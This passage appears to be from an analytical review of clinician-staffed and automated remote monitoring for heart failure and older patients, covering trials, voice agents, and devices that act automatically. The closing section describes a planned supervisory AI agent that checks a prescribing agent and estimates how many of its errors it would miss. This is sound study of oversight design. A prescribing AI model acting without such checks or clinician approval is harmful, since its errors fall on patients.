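Readmission is an awkward measure of a monitoring service, because a nurse who correctly sends a very ill person to hospital worsens the result. The German INH trial compared 352 patients whom nurses monitored by telephone with 363 who received usual care. Monitoring reduced deaths, but hospital admissions tended to rise, according to Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*.

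### TIM-HF2

The strongest result in favour of clinician-staffed monitoring comes from TIM-HF2. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (2018) reports that the trial randomised 1,571 German patients who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous year. Patients in the monitored group sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood oxygen and a rating of their own health to a central unit every day. Doctors and nurses staffed the unit, and patients could reach it day and night. Nurses rang each patient every month to teach them about their illness.

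Sources differ on how much the unit could do by itself. NIHR, the UK's public funder of health research, writes that it could adjust care or arrange an admission, while *Telemedicine improves outcomes in heart failure* describes it as making recommendations to the patient's own doctors. German law restricted remote treatment until 2018, so the unit probably made recommendations in most cases. Either way, it worked with the patient's GP and cardiologist under an agreed structure, which BEAT-HF's nurses lacked.

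The main outcome was days lost to death or to unplanned admissions for heart and circulation problems. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year, compared with 24.2 for the others. The death rate was 7.9 per 100 patients a year with monitoring and 11.3 without it, so about 29 people needed a year of monitoring to prevent one death. Monitored patients died at about 70% of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96).

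Most of the gain in days seems to have come from preventing deaths. According to NIHR, unplanned hospital stays took up 3.8 days a year in the monitored group and 5.6 in the other, which accounts for 1.8 days of the total 6.4-day difference.

The result is less certain than the hazard ratio suggests. The confidence interval for the main outcome ran from a 35% reduction to no reduction at all. Everyone knew who was being monitored, which can influence decisions about admission but is unlikely to affect the count of deaths. The analysis also left out 33 people who withdrew before the study started, 31 of whom had been assigned to monitoring. If they were sicker than average, excluding them made monitoring look better than it was, and even a small bias could matter when the result is so close to the threshold of statistical significance.

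When the trial ended, the unit stopped monitoring the patients, and Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention*, followed 1,344 of them for another year. The two groups did about equally well that year. The ratio of days lost was 0.97, and 60 people died in the previously monitored group, compared with 65 in the other.

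The disappearance of the benefit after monitoring stopped suggests that it depended on someone continuing to watch and respond. On the day monitoring stopped, the monitored patients scored better than the others on a self-care questionnaire, so the nurses' teaching had apparently had some effect. If education had been the main cause of the benefit, some of it should have lasted, unless patients soon dropped their new habits.

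The follow-up can't settle the question, though. Monitoring may have kept some very ill people alive through the first year, which would have raised the number of deaths in the second. The study was also too small to rule out a lasting benefit, since the confidence interval for deaths ran from a 35% reduction to a 31% increase.

### Why the results differ

*Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, attributes TIM-HF2's success to the continuous presence of clinicians and a planned response when a patient got worse. This is plausible, but the first TIM-HF trial used the same kind of monitoring unit, with specialists available day and night, and had no effect on deaths.

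The two trials differed mainly in their choice of patients. The researchers used the TIM-HF data to identify the kind of patient who seemed to benefit, then designed TIM-HF2 around people with a heart failure admission in the previous 12 months. TIM-HF had accepted admissions up to 24 months earlier. But a recent admission can't be enough for patients to benefit, because everyone in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had just been in hospital.

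Two trials of implanted heart devices, described by Spethmann and colleagues, show what can go wrong between an alert and a response. OptiLink-HF, the unsuccessful trial of alerts based on electrical resistance across the chest, enrolled 1,002 patients and gave doctors two working days to respond. About 24% of the alerts never reached them, and the response was inappropriate in 40% of cases. Some patients were contacted late or not at all, and others didn't get the treatment they needed. A later analysis suggested that patients did better when doctors handled the alerts properly, but clinics that answer alerts promptly may also give better care in other ways.

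In the IN-TIME trial of 664 patients, the device sent data every day, and a nurse called patients about anything abnormal and discussed it with a doctor. Over the trial, 3.0% of monitored patients died, compared with 8.2% of the others. Heart failure admissions hardly differed between the groups. The device's manufacturer paid for the trial.

| Trial | Who reviewed the data | When | Who could change treatment | Main result |
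|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Coordinators at the patient's cardiology practice | Weekdays | The patient's cardiologist | No benefit |
| BEAT-HF | Call-centre nurses | Daily | The patient's own doctors | No benefit |
| OptiLink-HF | Doctors at the patient's clinic | Within two working days | The same doctors | No benefit |
| IN-TIME | Nurses and doctors at the trial clinics | Devices sent data daily | Clinic doctors | Better combined score, fewer deaths |
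| TIM-HF | Doctors and nurses at a central unit | Unit staffed day and night | The unit, with the patient's own doctors | No effect on deaths |
| TIM-HF2 | Doctors and nurses at a central unit | Unit staffed day and night | The unit, with the patient's own doctors | Fewer days lost, fewer deaths |

No single feature of the trials explains the results. Tele-HF's cardiologists had full power to change treatment, and TIM-HF had specialists on duty at all hours, but neither trial showed a benefit. Success may have required several things at once, including high-risk patients who sent their data reliably and clinicians who could act on it quickly. TIM-HF2's result may also have been partly due to chance.

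Newer evidence hasn't resolved this. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a systematic review from July 2025, covered 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients and found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure*, another German study, found no reduction in deaths over 33 months after a year of monitoring. Among patients who died, those who had been monitored died about nine months earlier on average. The researchers suggest these patients may have been sicker when they joined.

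### Nights and weekends

Winkler, Koehler and colleagues, in *Is 24/7 remote patient management in heart failure necessary?*, looked at how 1,119 monitored patients in the two TIM-HF trials used emergency help. The patients made 768 emergency calls over 1,383 patient-years, 69% of them outside business hours. About half went to the trial's own unit and half to the public emergency service.

Emergencies seem to be spread fairly evenly through the week, since 69% of them fell outside working hours and a 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it. A service that closes in the evening and at weekends will therefore be shut for most of them.

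Only 19% of the calls were for worsening heart failure, while 39% had another cardiovascular cause and 42% were unrelated to the heart. A system that automatically treated every emergency in these patients as heart failure would have been wrong about four times out of five. The unit's doctors could question the caller, open the record and ask for fresh readings. When patients went to hospital, doctors there confirmed the unit's diagnosis in 83% of cases.

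The unit sent 202 of its 379 callers to hospital and advised the other 177 to stay at home. All those who stayed at home were alive a week later. With 177 calls, the true risk of death could still have been as high as about 1.7%, and survival for a week doesn't prove that the advice was right. Still, a rule that sent every caller to hospital would have added 177 journeys with no evident gain in survival over that week.

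By comparison, 84% of calls to the public emergency service ended in an admission. People who felt very ill may have been more likely to call an ambulance, so the difference doesn't show that the unit prevented admissions.

These figures are easy to overinterpret because they concern patients who rang for help, not alerts raised by software. Winkler and colleagues describe the emergency line as running day and night but the ordinary remote management as running only during business hours, whereas Spethmann and colleagues describe both as running around the clock. The study therefore supports having a doctor answer calls overnight more strongly than it supports having one review the day's weights overnight.

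Such a doctor would take few calls. In a service with 500 similar patients, the same rate would produce about 280 emergency calls a year. If half went to the service and 69% of those came out of hours, the doctor would take about two a week, so several services could reasonably share a doctor.

Germany's routine telemonitoring service provides less cover than TIM-HF2, the trial that justified it. Since the country adopted telemonitoring as standard care, centres have had to review data at least five days a week, or every day for the most severely ill patients. They have 24 hours to process an alert and up to 48 hours to tell the patient's doctor that action is needed. Those limits suit a slow gain in weight but would be far too long for most of the emergencies that patients rang about, so TIM-HF2's lower death rate may not carry over to this service.

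### Programmes for older people

Esser and colleagues point out that the early heart failure trials mostly enrolled younger and less frail people than the patients at La Porte Verte. The entry rules made this likely, since Tele-HF excluded people who lived in nursing homes, had severe cognitive impairment or couldn't stand on a scale, and BEAT-HF excluded people with dementia. Both trials reported results for older participants separately. In BEAT-HF, 50.6% of monitored patients over 65 went back into hospital, compared with 52.1% of unmonitored patients in that age group, and Tele-HF found no benefit in people aged 65 and over either.

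Presage, the French system in which care aides answer questions about their clients, was designed for an older group. *Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* (Veyron, Deparis and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month test of the system on 118 residents with a mean age of nearly 83. Aides took a median of 102 seconds to complete the weekly questionnaire. When the algorithm predicted a high risk of an emergency hospital stay in the next 14 days, a coordinating nurse or aide checked what had changed and could ask the resident's doctor or other services to step in.

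The system raised 92 alerts, 46 of which led to some intervention. An emergency hospital stay followed 4 of those 46 alerts (9%), compared with 25 of the 46 that led to no intervention (54%). The researchers conclude that intervening prevented hospital stays in more than 91% of cases.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the study had no control group and the interventions weren't randomised. Responses took two days on average, so a resident who went to hospital on the first day would usually have had no time to receive an intervention, and her stay would be counted as a result of not intervening. An intervention could also be a planned hospital stay, which wasn't counted as an emergency. The 46 interventions went to only 14 residents, who may have differed from the 33 whose alerts led to none. At most three of the five authors were independent of the company that makes the system.

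Havreng-Théry and colleagues also compared the company's system with a control group, matching 60 monitored people living at home with 60 others of similar age, sex and dependency. Ten of the monitored people had an emergency hospital stay, against 15 of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One monitored person died, against six of the others. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are very small and the study was retrospective. Only the monitored people had to agree to take part in the intervention, and people who agree to take part are often healthier.

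Getting staff to use the system was difficult, even though the questionnaire was short. In the assisted living study, only 7 of 27 trained aides and 9 of 20 coordinating nurses used it regularly, and some aides changed jobs during the study. An alert can't reach a nurse if nobody has answered the questions, and automating the response to alerts wouldn't get more staff to answer them.

Minder, a British research programme for people with dementia, requires less of the household. *Information Theory Inspired Pattern Analysis for Time-Series IoT Data* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes motion sensors around the home, plugs that record appliance use, and a mat that measures breathing and heart rate during sleep. Participants have a mean age of 79. When the platform raises an alert, a monitoring team asks the person or their carer what happened. The cause might be a fall, an infection,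 agitation or a bad night.

Researchers also use the team's findings from these checks as labels to train and test the software. A system that responded automatically, without anyone checking what had happened, would lose this source of correction. The labels are incomplete because the team mostly records events in response to alerts. An infection that the sensors missed may go unlabelled, and software trained on these data could then learn to treat it as normal. The 2023 study tests methods for analysing the data and doesn't report whether participants' health improved as a result.

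### How often escalation changes care

Trials of whole services rarely report what happened after each alert, but a study of a transplant programme at the Mayo Clinic does. *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* (El Mokahal, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports on 116 people who sent in their symptoms, vital signs and breathing test results from home. Nurses reviewed abnormal results using a decision tree and passed those that seemed important to transplant coordinators, who could involve a doctor.

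Of 470 escalations, 342 (72.8%) led to no change in care beyond continued monitoring. The other 128 led to one or more of the following:

| Response | Escalations | Share of all 470 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra tests | 70 | 14.9% |
| A change in treatment | 47 | 10.0% |
| An earlier clinic visit | 41 | 8.7% |
| An emergency department visit | 8 | 1.7% |
| A hospital admission | 5 | 1.1% |

The case for clinician review depends heavily on which of these responses software would have triggered. If software had requested another breathing test after every escalation, most of the requests would have been unnecessary but almost harmless. If it had instead changed the patient's drugs every time, nine in ten of the changes would have been ones the clinicians chose not to make.

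Leaving treatment unchanged isn't always correct, and the study doesn't report how many of the 342 escalations should have led to further action. Of the 64 unplanned admissions for which patients had sent data in the previous week, only 31 followed an escalation. Better decisions about escalations couldn't have helped with the other 33, because no escalation preceded them.

These patients differ from frail older adults in ways that probably make their alerts easier to interpret. Their median age was 63.5, and the programme had measured each patient's baseline lung function. They had all spent weeks near the clinic with a caregiver before going home, and the programme excluded anyone who needed monitoring in a nursing facility. More than half the escalations came from a fall in lung function, which has far fewer likely causes after a transplant than confusion or fatigue has in a 90-year-old.

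### The comparison these trials leave out

All the heart failure trials above compare monitoring with usual care. The monitored patients received devices, attention, teaching and quicker access to treatment as well as a clinician's judgement about their alerts, so a trial that finds a benefit can't show how much of it came from the judgement. A lack of benefit is also hard to interpret, because the clinicians may have decided well but too late, or the readings may have given too little warning to act on.

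In CHAMPION, a North American trial that Spethmann and colleagues describe, all 550 patients had a pressure sensor implanted in an artery of the lung, but doctors used the readings to guide treatment in only one group. That group had a 39% lower risk of heart failure admissions. Because everyone had the implant, the result is better evidence of the value of acting on the data than a comparison with unmonitored patients would be. The company that sells the sensor paid for the trial. The trial did not test whether software following a fixed rule would have done as well as doctors with the same readings.

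A trial of clinician review would give both groups the same devices, alert software and list of permitted responses. In one group, an alert about Mrs Pell's weight gain of 2.3 kg would go to a nurse, who would choose a response or reject the alert. In the other, software would choose from the same list and act at once. Both groups would keep their scheduled calls with a nurse and an emergency number staffed by a doctor. If the automatic group lost this human contact as well as review, the trial couldn't separate the effects of the two.

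The list should start with responses that do little harm when wrong, such as a repeat reading, a telephone call or an earlier appointment. A change in diuretic dose could follow if the results were reassuring. Researchers would need to record how long each response took, how many real events got no response, and how often a response caused harm, such as dehydration after an unnecessary dose. Assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in should judge those outcomes.

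Randomising whole services would be better than randomising individual patients. If software handled half of a nurse's patients, she would have more time for the rest and would probably make better decisions about them. The trial would then compare automatic response with review by a nurse whose workload was lighter than usual.

Size is the main obstacle. For two groups of independent patients, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

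*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients who have the outcome. In Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, a little over half of the patients died or returned to hospital within six months. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 patients per group, or twice as many as TIM-HF2 in total. Detecting a fall to 48% would take about 9,800 per group. Randomising whole services would push both numbers higher, because patients in the same service tend to have similar outcomes.

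A smaller trial could randomise individual alerts to a nurse or an automatic rule and measure what happens in the next few days. Alerts are plentiful, since BEAT-HF alone recorded 18,531 readings over the threshold from 715 patients. It couldn't show an effect on deaths, and it would have to account for repeated alerts from the same patient. But it could show fairly quickly which kinds of alert a nurse handles better than a rule, and how much of that advantage is lost when the nurse takes a day to respond.

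## Automated messages, voice calls and treatment changes

The mildest automatic response to an alert is a message asking the older person whether anything is wrong. As with the phone call in the earlier worked example, these messages can be worth sending even if most are unnecessary, but only if people answer them.

### Emails and text messages

*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of automatic messages with 48 people in the US Pacific Northwest. The participants had incomes at or below the federal poverty level and at least two chronic conditions. Most lived in subsidised housing, and 44 lived alone. Their mean age was 76, though the youngest was 54. The study excluded people with dementia.

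Sensors in each home recorded movement, and software compared each resident's recent behaviour with their usual routine. The software raised alerts about changes such as two days without leaving home, less use of the kitchen or a disturbed night. It suppressed repeats of the same type of alert for a week, but still produced 4,719 alerts in about six months, or nearly four a week for each resident.

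For each alert, the software first emailed the resident a link to a short survey. If the resident didn't reply within an hour, it sent a text message. It then tried a relative or friend whom the resident had named as a support person, first by email and then by text. If nobody replied, a community health worker phoned the resident and could bring in a nurse.

| Who responded | Alerts | Share of all 4,719 |
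|---|---:|---:|
| Resident, to the email | 74 | 1.57% |
| Resident, to the text message | 368 | 7.79% |
| Support person, to the email | 112 | 2.37% |
| Support person, to the text message | 246 | 5.21% |
| Health worker or nurse | 3,698 | 78.36% |

Residents answered the automatic messages for only 800 alerts, or 17%. Relatives and friends answered about 8% of the alerts that reached them. Health workers and nurses dealt with most of the rest. They made 1,060 contacts with residents, which led to 72 interventions. Many of these were simple, such as a health worker listening to the resident's worries or recommending rest and more to drink, or a nurse advising the resident to take medicines as prescribed. Nurses suggested a same-day call to a doctor six times and recommended urgent care about five times.

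An unanswered message was a very poor sign of danger, because 93% of the alerts needed no action. If the software had called an ambulance whenever neither the resident nor the support person replied, it would have called about 3,900 to find the few people who needed urgent care.

The system was also slow. It delivered alerts only from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so an alert from Friday night reached the resident on Monday morning. Health workers responded to 221 alerts within an hour and took more than five hours to respond to the others. That would be too slow for an emergency, and the researchers told residents not to rely on the system in one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the 72 interventions improved anyone's health.

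Residents liked the programme but much preferred telephone calls to messages. Many feared fraud and answered only numbers they recognised, so several saved the research team's number. One asked for the alerts to a support person to stop because they were wrong and might alarm her. Another had symptoms but took the lack of an alert as a sign of being well. The researchers had warned participants against this at enrolment, so a warning then evidently isn't enough.

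### Automated calls that nearly everyone answered

Automated calls did far better in a rural county of South Korea. For *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025), Jang, Ji and colleagues enrolled 100 people with a mean age of 76.5, about two-thirds of whom lived alone. Software telephoned them five times over six months to ask about their health and daily activities. Everyone still in the programme answered each call except the one at five months, which about 92% answered.

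Participants in the Korean study received five scheduled calls in six months, while each resident in the American study received about 98 alerts, many of which they considered wrong. Answering a telephone is also easier than opening a link and filling in a survey. Staff from the local health centre had visited the Korean participants at home to install a smart speaker, so they were already familiar with the programme.

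The participants were also a selected group. Of 556 suitable people, 250 refused, and the researchers then excluded 128 for poor hearing, 59 for cognitive impairment and 19 for short life expectancy. Poor hearing and cognitive impairment ruled out 187 of the 306 people who had not refused, or 61%. A service that depended on automated calls would need another way to reach such people. Milder cognitive problems were less of an obstacle, since 59 of the 100 participants had scores that the researchers classed as cognitive dysfunction.

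Help can be slow to arrive even when the answer rate is high. Software sorted the answers into positive and negative, but staff looked at the results only once a month, so someone who reported getting worse just after a review could wait four weeks. The smart speaker also asked a question every day. By default, it flagged a person for a follow-up call after three days of silence, and staff made those calls on working days.

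In an emergency, participants could say "Help me" to reach a control centre staffed day and night. The speaker connected to the centre three times, each time because of a voice recognition error. Anxiety and depression scores improved over the six months, but the study had no comparison group, and the main outcome, the burden on family carers, didn't change significantly.

Answer rates also depend on whether researchers count calls or people. In *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a 2026 randomised trial, only 49.5% of 5,498 attempted calls connected. If software rang each person up to three times, and each attempt had that same independent chance of connecting, it would reach 87% of people. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who are deaf or wary of strangers will tend to miss all three calls.

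### When a voice agent hands over to a clinician

A voice agent is software that telephones a person, recognises what they say and chooses its next question accordingly. In recent studies, voice agents have mostly collected information and left treatment decisions to clinicians.

*Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes weekly automated calls to 86 outpatients. The agent completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls (91.7%) and asked about symptoms and vital signs. Heart failure nurses reviewed the 1,962 alerts it raised, one for every two completed calls. The alerts led to 648 actions, including nurse calls (86.6%) and medication changes (7.9%, or about 51). As in the lung transplant programme, only a small share of alerts led to a change of treatment.

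The nurses spent an average of 2.4 minutes a week on each patient. At that rate, one nurse could manage 500 patients in 20 hours a week. The imaginary service described earlier needed 11 hours a day, but it checked readings daily. A weekly call could easily miss a weight gain as quick as Mrs Pell's.

Patients who received the calls had a lower rate of death or heart failure admission than 40 patients in usual care (hazard ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.96). The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed in health from the start. Cardiovascular deaths were also few, with one in the call group and four in usual care.

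*LOLATAO* (Santamaría, Antón-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) used monthly calls to follow 50 people in Spain, with a mean age of 75, who took anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Doctors decided in advance which answers should raise an alert, such as reporting a missed dose or a bleed. When a patient gave one of these answers, the system notified the responsible doctor, who read the patient's record and chose what to do. Of 296 alerts, 55 led to an intervention.

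Some of the answers were wrong. Fourteen patients reported impaired kidney function, but the medical team could confirm it for only eight. Kidney function affects the dose of several anticoagulants, so software that relied on the answers might have reduced a correct dose and left the patient less protected against a stroke. The researchers also used a formula to estimate that the calls saved doctors 110 hours a year. The calls lasted about 32 hours in total, so the estimate assumes that a doctor would have needed over 11 minutes for each.

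*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025), the one randomised trial of such calls in atrial fibrillation, found no clear benefit. It enrolled 103 patients (mean age 63.7) of a planned 385. Quality of life was 2 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group that received calls, but the confidence interval ran from 8 points lower to 12 points higher. When a patient gave a worrying answer, a researcher phoned within 24 to 48 hours and arranged clinical care if necessary.

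The trial fell short because another organisation took over the company that supplied the calls, and the service stopped. The researchers sent online surveys instead. Patients completed 67% of the telephone contacts and 53% of the online surveys, although the surveys came later in the programme, when people may have been losing interest anyway. Any service that replaces nurses' calls with a supplier's software needs a plan in case the supplier stops providing it.

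A wait of a day or two is acceptable for a patient who is unsure about her tablets, but not for one who mentions chest pain. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) proposes a design for patients who have just left hospital. A fixed list of danger signs, including chest pain and severe bleeding, would trigger an immediate transfer to a clinician, and the language model would play no part in that decision. Fixed triggers are easy to test and don't depend on how confident the model is, but they work less well for older people whose symptoms are vague. Someone having a heart attack may say only that she feels tired, so a service for people in their eighties would also need to transfer callers who are not their usual selves.

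Follow-up after routine surgery is easier because fewer things can go wrong. In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, an automated call a week after cataract surgery found no clinical concerns in 41.4% of patients. These patients could have skipped a clinician's call, but the rest would still have needed one.

### Defibrillators and the cost of acting too soon

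Some devices already treat older people automatically. An implanted defibrillator responds to heart rhythms that can kill within minutes, so a clinician has no time to approve each shock.

An implantable defibrillator senses every heartbeat through a wire inside the heart. If the rate stays above a set limit for long enough, the device checks whether the rhythm comes from the lower chambers, where fast rhythms are most dangerous. It may compare the shape of each beat with a normal one, or check how suddenly the fast rhythm began. If it identifies a rhythm from the lower chambers, it tries to interrupt it with a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, or gives a shock. It then checks the rhythm again and either stops or moves to the next treatment in the sequence. A clinician sets the rate limits, the delays and the sequence in advance.

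The device can mistake a fast but less dangerous rhythm, often atrial fibrillation, for a lethal one. Electrical noise from a damaged wire can also trigger a shock. The person is awake for these shocks, which are painful and frightening.

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, compared three sets of device settings in 1,500 patients, who were in their early sixties on average. Under conventional settings, the device treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more after a delay of 2.5 seconds or less. A second group's devices left rates below 200 untreated. Compared with conventional settings, this lowered the risk of a first inappropriate treatment, whether pacing or a shock, by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. A third group, whose devices waited a minute before treating rates between 170 and 199, had a similar drop in inappropriate treatment. Many fast rhythms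 evidently stop without treatment, and conventional devices had been treating them too soon.

Clinicians made these devices safer without reviewing a single shock before it happened. They compared settings across many patients and then changed the rule.

A defibrillator can prevent sudden cardiac death in older people without prolonging their lives. In the DANISH trial, Køber and colleagues (2016) studied 1,116 people whose heart failure didn't come from blocked arteries. Defibrillators halved sudden cardiac deaths but didn't significantly reduce deaths overall. Younger patients appeared to benefit, while those aged 68 or over did not, probably because they more often died of something a shock can't treat. About 6% of patients given a defibrillator had an inappropriate shock. Clinicians are therefore most needed when deciding whether to implant the device and, later, whether to switch off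 its shocks when a patient is dying.

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. The sensor sends a reading every few minutes, and software adjusts the dose. Most systems are hybrids, in which the pump controls background insulin but the user still enters meals.

One widely used program, Control-IQ, predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead. With its standard settings, it responds as follows:

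| Predicted glucose (mmol/L) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stop background insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.2 | Reduce background insulin |
| 6.3 to 8.9 | Keep the programmed rate |
| Above 8.9 | Increase background insulin |
| Above 10 | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction is only 60% of the dose that the ordinary formula would give, which leaves room for error. A clinician and the patient choose the background rates and the figures used to calculate insulin doses from glucose and food. If the pump loses contact with the sensor, it returns to the programmed background rate.

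Low glucose is the main danger, because it can cause confusion, falls and loss of consciousness, and older people may have weaker warning symptoms. Boughton and colleagues (2022) tested a hybrid system in 37 people aged 60 or over with type 1 diabetes. Each participant used it for 16 weeks and spent another 16 weeks with a sensor and a pump that didn't adjust itself. Glucose stayed in the target range 79.9% of the time with automation and 71.4% without it, a gain of about two hours a day. The two episodes of severe low glucose both occurred without automation.

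In the larger AIDE trial (Kudva and colleagues, 2025), which enrolled 82 people aged 65 or over, automated insulin delivery reduced the time participants spent with low glucose. A simpler pump that could only suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose reduced that time by a similar amount. Much of the safety benefit may therefore come from letting software withhold a drug, which is easier to justify than letting it give more.

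These systems still go wrong. Sleeping on the sensor can produce a falsely low reading, so the pump withholds insulin the person needs. A blocked tube can stop insulin from reaching the body while the software keeps signaling the pump to deliver more. People in trials have training and can usually respond to an alarm, but someone with dementia who enters the same meal twice could receive a dangerous dose, however well the software handles the background insulin.

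Software can also change doses more slowly, within a plan that a clinician has prescribed. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Nayak and colleagues in which people with type 2 diabetes reported their insulin use and morning glucose to a voice assistant, which told them how to adjust their long-acting insulin under the prescribed plan. Users of the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of the comparison group did so within the eight-week trial. The trial had only 32 participants, with a mean age of 55, so it is weak evidence about frail older people.

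### Would a change of tablets be safe?

Defibrillators and insulin pumps can deliver treatment without approval each time because they meet four conditions. They directly measure what they are meant to correct, and the effect of treatment shows quickly enough for the device to adjust. A clinician has accepted a limit on each action, and there is a tested fallback if a sensor or another part fails. An insulin pump meets these conditions less fully than a defibrillator because its sensor readings lag behind blood glucose and insulin keeps working for hours after the pump stops.

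Tablets for heart failure and high blood pressure compare less well:

| Treatment | What the system measures | When the effect shows | Possible limit | If readings stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | Heart rhythm | Seconds | A programmed sequence | Self-tests can alert the patient or clinic |
| Insulin pump | Glucose under the skin | Minutes to hours | Maximum doses | Return to the programmed rate |
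| Blood pressure tablet | Pressure in the arm | Days to weeks | One step in an agreed plan | Keep the current dose |
| Extra diuretic | Weight and symptoms | About a day for weight, longer for kidney harm | One extra tablet for three days | End the extra dose on time |

The diuretic's effects are the hardest to measure. Weight is only a rough guide to excess fluid, as the poor results of the 2 kg rule showed. It responds fairly quickly to the drug, but it falls whether the patient is losing excess fluid or becoming dehydrated. Only a blood test shows whether the drug is harming the kidneys or disturbing the body's salts.

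Patients who follow the European guideline already raise their own dose, so not every patient needs a clinician to approve each increase. But these patients know things that a scale can't measure. Mrs Pell knows that she has run out of tablets, and she would know if she had been vomiting all night. Software could ask about both before suggesting an extra dose. If it got no answer, or one it couldn't interpret, it should pass the alert to a nurse. An implanted pressure sensor, like the one in the CHAMPION trial, would give a more direct measurement than a scale.

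Blood pressure comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the cuff measures what the tablet is meant to change. There is also good evidence for using rules agreed in advance. In the British TASMIN-SR trial, McManus and colleagues (2014) studied 552 people, aged about 70 on average, with high blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease or stroke. Half measured their own pressure at home and followed a three-step plan agreed with their GP. Those whose readings stayed too high for two months in a row moved to the next step without another consultation. After a year, this group's systolic pressure was 9.2 mmHg lower than the usual-care group's, with no clear increase in side effects.

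Patients applied the rules in that trial, but software could apply the same ones. The trial covered people who could measure their own blood pressure reliably, and excluded those with dementia and those whose pressure dropped sharply when they stood up. The last group matters most here, because a seated reading can look normal in someone who faints after standing up. For a frail patient, a service would need standing readings, a question about dizziness and recent blood tests before it let software raise a dose.

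Changing the dose of a drug the patient already tolerates is also safer than starting a new one, given the past drug reactions that doctors reported in the kidney study. Reducing or pausing a blood pressure drug after repeated low readings might be a sensible start, as it resembles a pump suspending insulin. But this wouldn't suit every drug, since suddenly stopping a beta-blocker can cause harm.

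### Agents that prescribe for heart failure

Several groups want software to go further and manage heart failure drugs as a specialist would. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial of an assistant that recommends which drugs to start and when to raise the dose. The 60 patients had newly diagnosed heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly. Half saw non-medical staff who used the assistant every two weeks, and the others had standard care from doctors or nurses. After 12 weeks, the assistant group had better drug treatment and lower levels of NT-proBNP, the blood marker of heart strain.

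However, a cardiologist on call approved the recommendations, according to The Christ Hospital's *AI Assistant Helps Recently Hospitalized Patients with Heart Failure Diagnosis*. The trial therefore supports using software and non-medical staff in place of some clinic visits, but it doesn't test what would happen without the cardiologist's approval. The regular two-week schedule may also explain part of the benefit.

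ADVOCATE, a programme funded by the US federal health research agency ARPA-H, aims to remove that approval for many decisions. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for an agent that clinicians would prescribe to people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. The agent would talk to patients, read their records and wearable data, and change prescriptions by itself for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation.

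Mistakes show up much sooner with some of these treatments than with others. A blood pressure reading can reveal within days that a dose of blood pressure medication is too high. There is usually no such early sign with an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation, and the first evidence of a wrong dose may be a bleed or a stroke.

The solicitation also asks for a supervisory agent to check the first agent's decisions in real time. It would let some decisions proceed, send others to a clinician, and switch the first agent into a safe mode if its reasoning got worse. Health systems would have to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. In other situations, the stated goal is to move past the current practice of having clinicians approve the software's output before anyone acts on it.

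ARPA-H has since chosen the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing patient-facing agents, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Updoc's design gives the conversational software no clinical authority. Before any proposed action goes ahead, a separate set of rules written by clinicians must confirm that it fits an approved protocol, a safeguard similar to the limits on an insulin pump. The developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

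The January 2026 solicitation sets two targets for the end of the second year: a serious error rate below 3%, and more than 95% of the agent's actions judged appropriate. Suppose a service had 500 patients, the agent made one treatment decision a week for each, and 3% of those decisions contained a serious error. That would be 780 serious errors among 26,000 decisions a year. If the supervisor judged 95% of both good and bad decisions correctly, it would catch 741 of the errors, miss 39, and also stop 1,261 sound decisions. Clinicians would then review about 2,000 stopped decisions a year, or 38 a week, instead of all 26,000.

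That large saving depends on the supervisor catching the first agent's errors. A supervisor that caught only 70% of them would miss 234 a year. ARPA-H asks the teams to develop the two agents independently so that the supervisor can judge the first agent accurately, though both would still rely on the same patient records.

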